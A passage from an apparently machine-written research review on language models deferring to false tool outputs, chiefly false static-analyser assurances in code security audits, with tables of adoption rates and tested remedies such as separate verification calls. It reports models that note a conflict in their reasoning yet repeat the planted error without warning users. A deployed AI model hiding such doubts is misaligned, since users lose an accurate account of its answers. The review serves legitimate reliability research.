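Some of the models' explanations suggest that they decided first and found reasons afterward. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt named a principal security engineer as the author. It identified the defect in two of them and part of it in two more, but its explanation was clearly wrong in the other five. In one of those five, duplicate names in an input file could crash the program, but the model reported a dangling pointer that did not exist. These are only nine cases from one model, though, and they involved a claim about the author, not a tool's verdict.

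The prompt also left little room for checking. It told the models not to explain their thinking and limited the stated reason to ten words. Liu and Gao, by contrast, asked for step-by-step analysis. The experiment shows that a bare verdict can change a model's answer without improving it, but a model with more space to reason might respond differently.

### Comparing alarms with assurances

Liu and Gao's measure of asymmetry tests whether a shift in a model's willingness to flag code could also explain its response to detailed notes. If notes had only that effect, false alarms should push verdicts towards "vulnerable" about as much as false assurances push them towards "safe", and the asymmetry would be close to zero. In the replication with seven models, the asymmetry was clearly positive.

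A similar calculation is possible for bare labels, using Shahriar and colleagues' published rates and taking the runs without a label as the baseline:

| False claim | Shift towards "safe" from assurances | Shift towards "vulnerable" from alarms | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", eight models | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| "Passed" or "did not pass", eight models | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
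| Notes about particular operations, seven models | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

For the labels, the average asymmetry is near zero, as expected if the labels shift a model's leaning, although individual models range from −0.29 to 0.28. The assurances had similar effects in all three rows. The effects of the alarms differed most. A bare alarm made the models more likely to flag harmless code, while a false alarm about a particular operation made them less likely to flag repaired code. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and prompts, and Liu and Gao's baseline was a set of true notes.

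A strong tendency to answer "vulnerable" could explain an alarm shift of zero, but not a negative one. The asymmetry would also be positive if false notes of either kind made a model more likely to answer "safe". This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the DeepSeek models' written answers quoted the checks that disproved false alarms, and a greater tendency to answer "safe" would not by itself lead them to do that.

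### False results from other tools

Models also defer to tools that have nothing to do with code. Research on knowledge conflicts, in which a text contradicts what a model learned in training, had already shown this: in *ClashEval* (2024), models gave up their own correct answer for incorrect retrieved content in more than 60% of cases. Yang and colleagues extended this work to agents that call tools themselves. They tested 14 models on three tasks:

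- **Web search.** The agent answered one of 418 factual questions. A model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
- **Sub-agent.** The agent asked a second model to summarise documents and received a summary with one false main claim. In a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, the design used convolution instead of attention.
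- **Code executor.** The agent ran code to solve one of 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided the output by a factor of up to two, and in half of the problems they also reversed its sign.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

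Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the arithmetic results. Four OpenAI models solved 85% to 94% of the problems by themselves but adopted the wrong output on 49% to 60% of those they could solve.

The models filtered out some errors. They adopted 56% of the wrong numbers that kept the correct sign, but only 15% of those with the sign reversed. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the German chancellor, the adoption rate fell from 68.0% to 12.6%. Models seem to reject many results that look wrong at a glance but accept many that take work to disprove. An assurance that cites a plausible line of code would pass such a quick check.

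The researchers also ran a smaller search test on four other models, with 90 questions:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models resisted false results somewhat better than the average of the 14, but still adopted about half of them. The override rates are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 14% to 55%, and a question counted as one the model could answer if it answered correctly just once without the tool.

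An audit differs from these tasks because the model has the code that refutes the claim in front of it. In the search test, the agent could compare the results only with its memory and with further searches, which the researchers altered in the same way. In the summary test, it never saw the document. Accepting the tool's answer may be sensible in those situations. The adoption rate reached 94.7% in a test with questions about long texts, where the agent received only a sub-agent's reading report. Arithmetic is closer to an audit because the model can work out the answer from the problem itself. Adoption was lower there, but still high enough to show that a model that can check a claim won't necessarily rely on its own check.

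### Does the tool's format give a claim more weight?

Susan and colleagues suggested that a structured, definite report outweighs code whose meaning is harder to determine. Yang and colleagues tested a related idea by giving six models the same kinds of wrong content in three ways: as a tool result, as information from the user, and under a heading that read "Context". These are the adoption rates:

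| Content | Tool result | User's text | Context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Arithmetic output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Models were not generally more likely to accept a claim when it came from a tool. For search results and summaries, it made little difference whether the content came from the tool or the user, although individual models varied. Gemma-4-31B adopted 66% of the false search answers when they were presented as tool results and 84% when they were presented as user text. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rates were 81% and 75%.

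The difference was very large for arithmetic, but the format may not have caused it. In the tool runs, the prompt told the model to solve the problem with the code executor, and the wrong number came back from code the model had written. When the user supplied the number, there was no such instruction and no code. The model may have treated the executor's output as its own calculation and the user's number as a suggestion to check.

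Format also cannot explain why Liu and Gao's models treated alarms and assurances differently, because both appeared in the same list of notes.

### How models combine a claim with their own view

A model that reads a tool's claim may already favour another answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models combine the two, in more than ten million trials with 12 models and eight kinds of problem. For a choice between two answers, their formula amounts to:

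odds of the proposed answer afterwards = (odds beforehand)^w × strength of the proposal

The exponent w is the weight the model gives to its earlier view. Bayes' rule requires w = 1, so a smaller value means the model gives that view too little weight.

Suppose a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15. Its initial odds are 9 to 1 for the correct answer, 127, over 137, and then a calculator reports 137. If the report has a strength of 5, it should multiply the odds of 137 by 5, from 1/9 to about 0.56, so the model should keep 127. But if the model discounts its initial odds by raising them to the power w = 0.4, the same report brings the odds of 137 to (1/9)^0.4 × 5, or about 2.1, and the model switches to 137.

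In the arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models. It was lower when the number came as a tool result than when the user gave it in a sentence. This supports the idea that tool output outweighs a model's own judgement, at least in arithmetic, and fits the large difference that Yang and colleagues found for the code executor.

A model is more easily persuaded by a wrong answer if it was already likely to give that answer itself. Kawada and Kellis found that models were especially likely to accept errors that resembled their own. Their experiments did not include code audits, but if the same holds for code, an analyser's false claims would do the most harm where the model tends to make the same mistake, which is also where a second check would be most useful.

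The same degree of deference can help one model and harm another. The researchers derive the reliability that a source needs before consulting it improves a model's accuracy:

minimum reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong advice) / (accuracy with correct advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

If a model is right 80% of the time alone, 95% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice, it benefits from advice only when the source is right more than 67% of the time. A weaker model, with figures of 50%, 90% and 20%, benefits when the source is right more than 43% of the time. A tool that is right 55% of the time would therefore help the weaker model and harm the stronger one. Susan and colleagues' models may have been like the weaker model, since they were close to guessing without Slither's report and became slightly more accurate with it.

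### Doubts that do not change the answer

A model may also notice a problem and repeat the claim anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning behind answers that contained a planted error. Two Qwen models provided full reasoning traces for the arithmetic problems:

| Model | Answers with a planted error | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the correct value | Answer warns the user |
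|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 355 | 312 (88%) | 259 (73%) | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 173 | 166 (96%) | 111 (64%) | 12 (7%) |

The correct value is stronger evidence that the model could have corrected the error, because the researchers also counted doubts about rounding or formatting as conflicts. In the search test, conflicts appeared in the same two models' reasoning for 50% and 59% of such answers. The rate for the GPT models was only 4% to 15% across both tests, but the researchers could read only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts.

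Users would rarely have learned of these doubts. Across the search and arithmetic tests, 4.2% of answers that contained planted content included a warning. Most warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and without it the figure was 1.5%.

These traces are evidence against the simplest version of the idea that models agree because agreeing completes the task, in which a model stops as soon as it has an answer. The models often kept working, and nearly all of them made more calls to the code executor when its output was wrong. But the researchers altered every output for a given problem by the same factor, so a model that reran its calculation in the executor would get the same wrong number, which might look like confirmation. Some of the models that repeated the error may have compared their own calculation with several consistent results from the tool and trusted the tool.

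Kawada and Kellis found an even wider gap between checking an answer and using it. Some of their problems were logic puzzles, where a model can check a proposed solution just by making sure it satisfies every condition listed in the prompt. They first asked models to judge proposed solutions, then gave them the same proposals while asking them to solve the puzzle. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid solutions they had correctly rejected. In the most extreme case, a model rejected every invalid solution when judging it, then adopted all of them when solving the puzzle.

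Deepseek-chat showed the same gap with false assurances, but it was smaller. As in an audit, the logic puzzle prompt contains everything needed to refute the claim, so the gap does not depend on missing information.

One explanation is that the result of a check has little influence on the final answer. Kawada and Kellis could read from a Llama model's internal activity whether it judged a proposed answer valid, but altering that activity barely changed its decision. A model can therefore contain the information that a claim is wrong without using it. Models differ in this respect, since the same kind of change did affect a Gemma model's decision.

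If the model defers because agreeing completes the task, it should behave in much the same way. A proposed solution to a puzzle is already a full answer, so the model can finish by repeating it. Liu and Gao's pilot suggests that something similar can happen in an audit, since deepseek-chat called more functions safe after working through the analyser's points as a checklist. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could require the model to state in its final answer whether the tool's claim is correct. This should reduce deference considerably if the model defers because repeating the claim seems to complete the task. If its checks instead have little influence on its answers, it might reject the claim in one line and still rely on it in the next.

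### Training and agreement

Language models often agree with the views of their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. They also often abandon correct answers when someone challenges them, even with invalid arguments, according to research that Liu and Gao cite. Training could have produced a similar habit of accepting what tools report.

A general habit of agreement does not fit the audit results well. A model with that habit would also accept the analyser's false alarms, but Deepseek-chat disputed most of them. GPT 5.2 does not fit the explanation either, because it moved away from the "VULNERABLE" label.

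A narrower explanation is that models learn to trust tools because the tools are usually right in training. Yang and colleagues point out that tests of tool use have largely assumed correct results, so always accepting them doesn't lower a model's score. When they trained three models further on 194 examples of successful work with correct search results, adoption of wrong results rose by 12 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B, fell by 6 in Gemma-4-31B and hardly changed in Qwen3-30B. Practice with reliable tools can therefore increase deference but doesn't always, and such a small amount of extra training reveals little about how the habit first arose.

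### What an alarm gives a model to do

The explanation that best fits the audits is that a model starts searching when it gets an alarm and stops when it gets an assurance. An auditor's task is to find defects, and the model has to confirm the defect an alarm points to before reporting it. While looking for confirmation, it may find the check that disproves the alarm. An assurance gives the model one less possible defect to investigate, which would explain why the DeepSeek models often repeated a false assurance and moved on to another operation.

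However, the alarm has to be about a specific operation, so that the model has a claim it can check against the code. Shahriar and colleagues also compared asking models to verify that code followed secure-coding guidelines with asking them to identify possible violations. Asking for violations raised the share of vulnerable functions flagged by an average of 20 percentage points, but it also raised the share of harmless functions flagged by 18. This general instruction to look for problems did not make the models much better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code.

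It is less clear that the assurance itself ends the search, since detection did not improve when Liu and Gao removed the assurances from the notes. The missing alarm may matter more. But true notes about other operations did not lower accuracy, so the model may skip only the operations the analyser listed without an alarm and keep searching the rest of the function.

Reversing the task would test this explanation. A researcher could give a model the same functions and notes, but ask it to certify which operations are safe and to quote the code that protects each one. The model would then need to support each assurance it accepted, while an alarm would be a reason to leave an operation off the list. If models check whatever they have to report, they should catch more false assurances and fewer false alarms than before. If they still missed false assurances more often than false alarms, the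 more likely cause would be the difficulty of showing that a check is missing from the code.

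## What makes a model check the report?

During audits, deepseek-chat accepted false assurances, many of which it could have refuted, so a remedy has to make the model use an ability it already has. Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the analyser's notes. Instructions inside the audit prompt gave uncertain results. A separate call that checked the notes before the audit did better, and it clearly helped one of two models in a test planned in advance.

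### Eight ways to present the same notes

| Presentation | What changes |
|---|---|
| Quote first | The prompt tells the model to treat every note as unverified and to quote the relevant code before relying on it |
| Alarms only | The notes leave out all assurances |
| Reworded assurances | "holds here" becomes "to verify: the tool reports" |
| Source lines shown | The text of every line that a note cites appears beside the note |
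| Separate check, refutations withheld | Another call checks each claim, and the audit prompt omits those it refutes |
| Separate check, refutations shown | The audit prompt lists the refuted claims as contradicted by the code |
| Audit first | The model audits the function without notes, then reconsiders with them |
| Audit first, then checked notes | The model audits without notes, then reconsiders with checked notes and a list of refuted claims |

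The idea of auditing first comes from research on people, who rely less on an AI system's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it.

### A gain that shrank on new functions

Liu and Gao first tested the four presentations that need only one prompt on deepseek-chat, using the 83 vulnerable functions for which they had false assurances. With the plain notes, the model found 64% of them. With reworded assurances it found 82%, gaining 16 functions and losing one (p = 0.001, corrected for testing several presentations).

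Asking the model to quote the code first raised the share by 11 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The prompt may have weakened this instruction by describing the analysis as exact for the function's code before telling the model to treat every note as unverified.

Removing the assurances did not help when they were false, and when the notes were true, it lowered the share of vulnerable functions found by 10 percentage points (p = 0.021). A true assurance can point to a defect by showing which half of a check exists. In the gpac function, for example, a note that `pps_id` is not too large makes it easier to notice that nothing stops it from being negative.

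Including the source lines in the prompt had no effect either, even though they showed that the notes were false. In the gpac example, the prompt would include `return -1` beside the claim that this line checks for negative numbers.

Liu and Gao had measured the apparent benefit of rewording on the same functions they used to choose it, so they planned a replication on 192 other pairs from PrimeVul, which included longer functions and more types of defect. On the 66 vulnerable functions with false assurances, rewording raised the share the model found only from 38% to 45%. The model found ten functions that it had missed without rewording and missed five that it had found, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30).

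Selection probably explains part of the difference. When researchers pick the best of four presentations on a small sample, they tend to pick one that did well by chance. The new functions also left less to recover, since false assurances had lowered the share found by only 9 points, from about 47%. Rewording brought it nearly back to its original level.

The replication was too small to tell whether rewording has a moderate benefit or none. A rough 95% confidence interval from its counts runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 19. The result gives a team no good reason to rely on rewording, and the original estimate of an 18-point gain was probably too high.

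### Checking each claim in a separate call

After the failed replication, Liu and Gao developed the other four presentations on a new set of 237 pairs and kept 300 more pairs for a final test. The presentation that did best was the separate check with refutations shown. On the false assurance about gpac, it works like this:

1. The analyser claims that line 12 checks that `pps_id` is not negative before the program uses it to access the table.
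2. A verification call gives the model the function and all of the analyser's claims about it. The model must mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quote the lines that decide it. It does not have to say whether the function is vulnerable.
3. Line 12 contains only `return -1`, so the model should mark the claim as refuted and quote that line.
4. The audit prompt keeps the confirmed claims and marks the unclear ones. It lists the claim about line 12 separately, as one that the code contradicts, and tells the model not to rely on it.
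5. In a second call, the model audits the function with these notes.

One verification call covers all the claims about a function, so the method doubles the number of calls. The verification answer is short, but both calls have to include the whole function.

On the development pairs, this method raised the share of vulnerable functions found despite false assurances from 59% to 72% (corrected p = 0.032). Withholding the refuted claims raised it by only 6 points, so stating explicitly that the code contradicts a claim seems to matter. Auditing first added 5 points, and auditing first with checked notes added 6. Auditing first was also the only presentation that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points with the full set of true notes (p = 0.023).

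The researchers then fixed their hypotheses and ran the final test once:

| With false assurances, 141 vulnerable functions | deepseek-chat | qwen-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Share found, plain notes → checked notes | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Functions gained and lost | 23 and 6 | 15 and 7 |
| p-value | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| Answers disputing a note | 56 → 114 | 61 → 54 |

For deepseek-chat, the gain was almost as large as on the development pairs, and accuracy with true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not significant. The share of vulnerable functions that qwen-plus found with true notes also fell by 5 percentage points, though this could be chance (p = 0.11).

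The confidence intervals for the two gains overlap widely (5 to 19 points and −1 to 13), so these results do not establish that the method works for one model and fails for the other. The written answers are better evidence of a difference, because disputes doubled for deepseek-chat but did not increase for qwen-plus.

The method also did more than cancel the model's deference. On these functions, deepseek-chat found about 60% of the defects with true notes, 54% with false assurances and 66% after the method had checked the false assurances. A refuted assurance is a useful clue because it shows that a particular operation lacks a particular check. In this experiment, that operation was always the one with the defect. A production analyser's wrong assurance would give the same clue only if it concerned the defect.

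### Verification prompts for agents

Yang and colleagues also looked for remedies, using their agents with web search, a summarising sub-agent and a code executor. They added one of three instructions to the prompt:

- **Compare** tells the model to compare the tool's result with what it already knows and with the requirements of the task.
- **Verify** tells it to make one substantively different check if the result conflicts with either, such as a new search query or another way of doing the calculation.
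- **Disclose** tells it to report conflicting claims to the user and explain which one it used.

Each cell gives the average share of wrong results that six models adopted, followed by their accuracy when the tool was right:

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
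| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

The researchers prefer the instruction to verify because it reduced adoption with every tool and barely lowered accuracy. In comparisons on the same items, adoption fell by 4 points for search and summaries and by 10 for arithmetic. Most wrong search results still reached the final answer.

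The instruction to compare often reduced adoption more, but it could make a model stop using a good tool. With this instruction, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the runs with wrong results, the model received a planted answer for only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with 381 under the instruction to verify, probably because it answered many questions from memory without searching.

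Comparing helped most where the model had some knowledge of its own. It cut adoption from 33% to 11% for summaries of nineteenth-century novels, but only from 58% to 54% for papers published after the models' training data ended.

The instruction to verify also affected models differently. With the code executor, it lowered adoption by 29 points for GPT-5.4-nano but had no effect on Gemma-4-31B or Muse-Glimmer-30B. These tests may understate the instruction's value because the researchers also corrupted the follow-up results, whereas in practice a second source might be right.

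### Labels, further training and steering

A tool's provider could also label its results by reliability. When Yang and colleagues marked wrong search results as low-reliability and told the models to consider the label, adoption fell by 4 points. A high-reliability label made no significant difference, and neither did any label without that instruction. They labeled only wrong results, so the experiment does not show how often a low-reliability label would make a model reject a correct result.

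Further training gave mixed results. The researchers trained three models on search tasks in several ways. One method used examples of successful work, including some in which a model had resisted a wrong result. Another used pairs of answers and taught the model to prefer the one that resisted. A third rewarded correct answers, whether the search results were right or wrong. The table gives the change in adoption of wrong results, followed by the change in accuracy with correct results, in percentage points:

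| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with resistance | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| Preference pairs | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| Reward for correct answers | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Only training on preference pairs reduced adoption in all three models, and two of those reductions were small enough to be due to chance. The training sets had only 258 examples, 327 pairs and 452 questions, so larger ones might work better.

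Finally, the researchers tried activation steering, which changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it writes. They measured the average difference between activations after wrong and correct outputs from the code executor. Then they added a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model continued its answer.

A small dose helped Qwen3-30B. It adopted wrong outputs less often (45%, down from 58%), its accuracy on the same problems rose from 23% to 29%, and its accuracy with correct outputs stayed at 100%. At four times the dose, it adopted only 3% of wrong outputs, but it solved only 10% of the problems even when the executor was correct. With the small dose, Gemma-4-31B adopted slightly fewer wrong outputs (25%, down from 28%), but it also found the right answer less often on those problems (7%, down from 17%).

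### Why instructions looked better for agents than for audits

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues tested six models, with hundreds of items for most tools, and found that the instruction to verify produced average reductions of 4 to 10 points. Liu and Gao's replication tested one model on 66 functions, and rewording gained 8 points. An effect of that size can be clear in a large experiment but indistinguishable from chance in a small one. The agents' results also varied widely between models, so instructions were not reliable for agents either.

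The criteria for success also differ. An agent succeeds if it rejects a planted number, whether or not its own answer is right. An auditor has to reach the correct verdict, and it can reject a false assurance but still miss the defect.

Any explanation beyond these measured differences is conjecture. Recalculating a sum produces a number that can replace the tool's answer, but an auditor that rejects the claim about line 12 still has to work out whether any other line performs the check. An audit prompt may also contain notes on as many as twelve operations, and a model looking for defects may not check each one, whereas a model in a separate verification call has no other task.

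Liu and Gao point to a related result from ALIBI, a study of attacks on code reviewers, in which keeping unverifiable comments away from the model was a better defence than telling it to distrust them. But Liu and Gao never compared rewording with the separate check on the same unseen functions. To isolate the effect of separation, an experiment would have to give one model the same checking instructions twice, once inside the audit prompt and once in a separate call.

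### Asking for evidence before the verdict

Another approach is to make the model collect evidence before it answers. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested this on two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to detect code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overly long method.

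In one of their misleading prompts, they falsely told the model that the code had passed static analysis with no warnings, so the smell was "definitely absent", and asked it to answer "none" to match. In the evidence-first prompt, they instead quoted the user's statement as an unverified claim, gave the model a checklist for the smell, asked it to extract evidence from the code, and set a rule for turning the amount of evidence into a severity rating.

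The table gives recall for Qwen, followed by Llama:

| Smell | False tool result | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Class that does too much | 0.03 / 0.18 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Method that depends too heavily on other classes | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.39 / 0.59 |
| Class that only holds data | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.52 |
| Method that is too long | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.63 / 0.56 |

The false result almost stopped the models from reporting smells. However, the prompt had also told them what to answer, so the experiment measures how much they follow the user's instructions as well as how much they rely on the tool.

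The evidence-first prompt changed many things at once, so the improvement has several possible causes. The warning about the claim might have been enough on its own, as might the checklist or putting the order to answer "none" inside a quotation. Fahad and colleagues also give almost no recall figures for a neutral prompt, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from resisting the false claim and how much from a checklist that finds more smells in any case.

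A model that resisted the claim did not always judge the code well. When Qwen used the evidence-first prompt to look for classes that only hold data, 18% of the classes it flagged had the smell. According to the researchers, roughly 18% of all the samples contained a smell, so Qwen did no better than if it had picked classes at random.

The study also reports a "false alignment rate" of up to 100%, which it defines as the share of prompts in which the model wrongly agreed with the misleading claim. The true rate cannot have been that high, because most of the samples were clean and the model was right to agree about those. The published figure seems to count all agreement, so recall is the safer measure.

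### Program structure instead of findings

Susan and colleagues propose giving the model the facts Slither works from instead of its conclusions, since an instruction to disprove Slither's findings did not stop agreement from rising. These facts could take the form of a control-flow graph, which shows the orders in which statements can run, or static single assignment form, which gives every assigned value its own name so that a reader can tell which value reaches which line. Slither computes both, but its interface for language models does not provide them. The researchers did not test the proposal.

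*Representation Matters* (Stoltman, Tang and Cai, 2026) describes a related test. Alibaba's qwen3.6-plus was given 107 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul in ten forms and asked whether each contained a named type of defect. The model was right 53.5% of the time with the source code alone, 80.4% with a syntax tree and a control-flow graph, and 83.2% with a syntax tree and a dependence graph, which links each statement to the values and conditions it depends on. Adding the source code to the graphs often lowered accuracy.

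These are large gains, but the graphs may not be the main reason for them. The model received mostly code fragments, listed line by line with their types, and at most 15 dependency links per graph, so it may have benefited more from the compact listing than from the graph structure. The prompts also included worked examples only where they fit, so a shorter form could leave room for more of them. More than half of the functions concerned integer overflow, and the study used only one model.

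In triage, Chen and colleagues give the model program structure along with the alarm. In one case, an analyser warned that the web server nginx might copy too much text into a buffer, because it put no upper limit on the text's length. VulnSAGE gave the model the table the text comes from, whose longest entry is six bytes, and the declaration of the buffer, which holds 2,048 bytes. Without this kind of initial context, the system's accuracy was 15 to 27 percentage points lower. *VulTriage* (2026) turns the raw graphs into a short description in plain language.

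None of these experiments measured deference. A graph's main advantage here is that it contains no verdict for the model to copy, but it can still be wrong. If the analyser failed to work out which function a pointer refers to, the graph would lack a path that exists in the program. A model that relied on the graph could then miss a defect, as it might after reading a false report that the code is safe. No published experiment appears to have deliberately introduced an error of this kind.

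### Discovery first, verification second

Susan and colleagues' other main proposal is to split the audit into stages. A plain prompt would first collect as many possible defects as it can, and a step-by-step prompt would then try to remove the false ones. The researchers used both prompts separately but did not run them in sequence. Without Slither's report, the plain prompt found 31% of the defects, and a later stage that only removes findings cannot raise that figure.

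Other teams have built staged audits for smart contracts:

- *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner* (2025) describes an earlier system, GPTLens, in which models acting as auditors propose defects and another acts as a critic.
- *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026) has a model write five separate analyses. A verification stage then asks questions about each one, answers them from the code and drops the claims that fail.
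- *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) looks at each suspected defect again with more context. A function may seem open to reentrancy, for instance, when the function that calls it already has a guard.

All of these designs verify defects that a model has proposed, so they mainly protect against false alarms, which models often catch anyway. If the auditor believes a false assurance that the code is safe, the defect is never proposed and the verification stage has nothing to check. Of the staged designs tested so far, only Liu and Gao's separate check has been shown to catch false assurances before the audit.

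Susan and colleagues also suggest that models could write tests for tools such as Kontrol and Forge, which can check how a contract behaves. *Validating Solidity Code Defects using Symbolic and Concrete Execution* (2025) describes a system in which a model writes an exploit and one of these tools runs it. In the paper's example, Slither wrongly reported reentrancy in a contract and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same mistake, so a second opinion from a model may not be enough.

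### What a pipeline builder can justify now

A team has good reason to check an analyser's assurances before passing them to a model. Program analysis is the stronger check when it can settle a claim. Otherwise, the team can check the claims in a separate call and show the auditor which ones the code contradicts.

It is probably safer for the team to check only the assurances and pass every alarm on unchanged, because deepseek-chat rejected nearly half of the true alarms when Liu and Gao asked it to judge them. This is an inference, because the final test didn't check the two kinds of claim separately.

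The team should also run an audit without the report and save its findings. If the model finds the missing ownership check only in that audit, a person can review the difference. Because the model produces these findings without seeing the report, any agreement with the tool also counts as some independent evidence. Asking the model to reconcile its first verdict with the notes is a weaker safeguard, since auditing first did little against false assurances. With the verification call, the extra audit brings the total to three calls per function instead of one.

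Before relying on any of this, the team can plant errors in reports on its own code. Old security fixes are a good source because they show where the defect was and which check was missing. Some of the planted assurances should cite a real check that doesn't cover every case, since these are harder to refute than assurances that cite the wrong line. The team should also show the model true notes about the same operations for comparison, and score vulnerable and repaired functions separately.

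The prompt should be chosen on one set of functions and tested once on another. The test set also has to be fairly large, because even if a model accepted none of 20 planted assurances, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.
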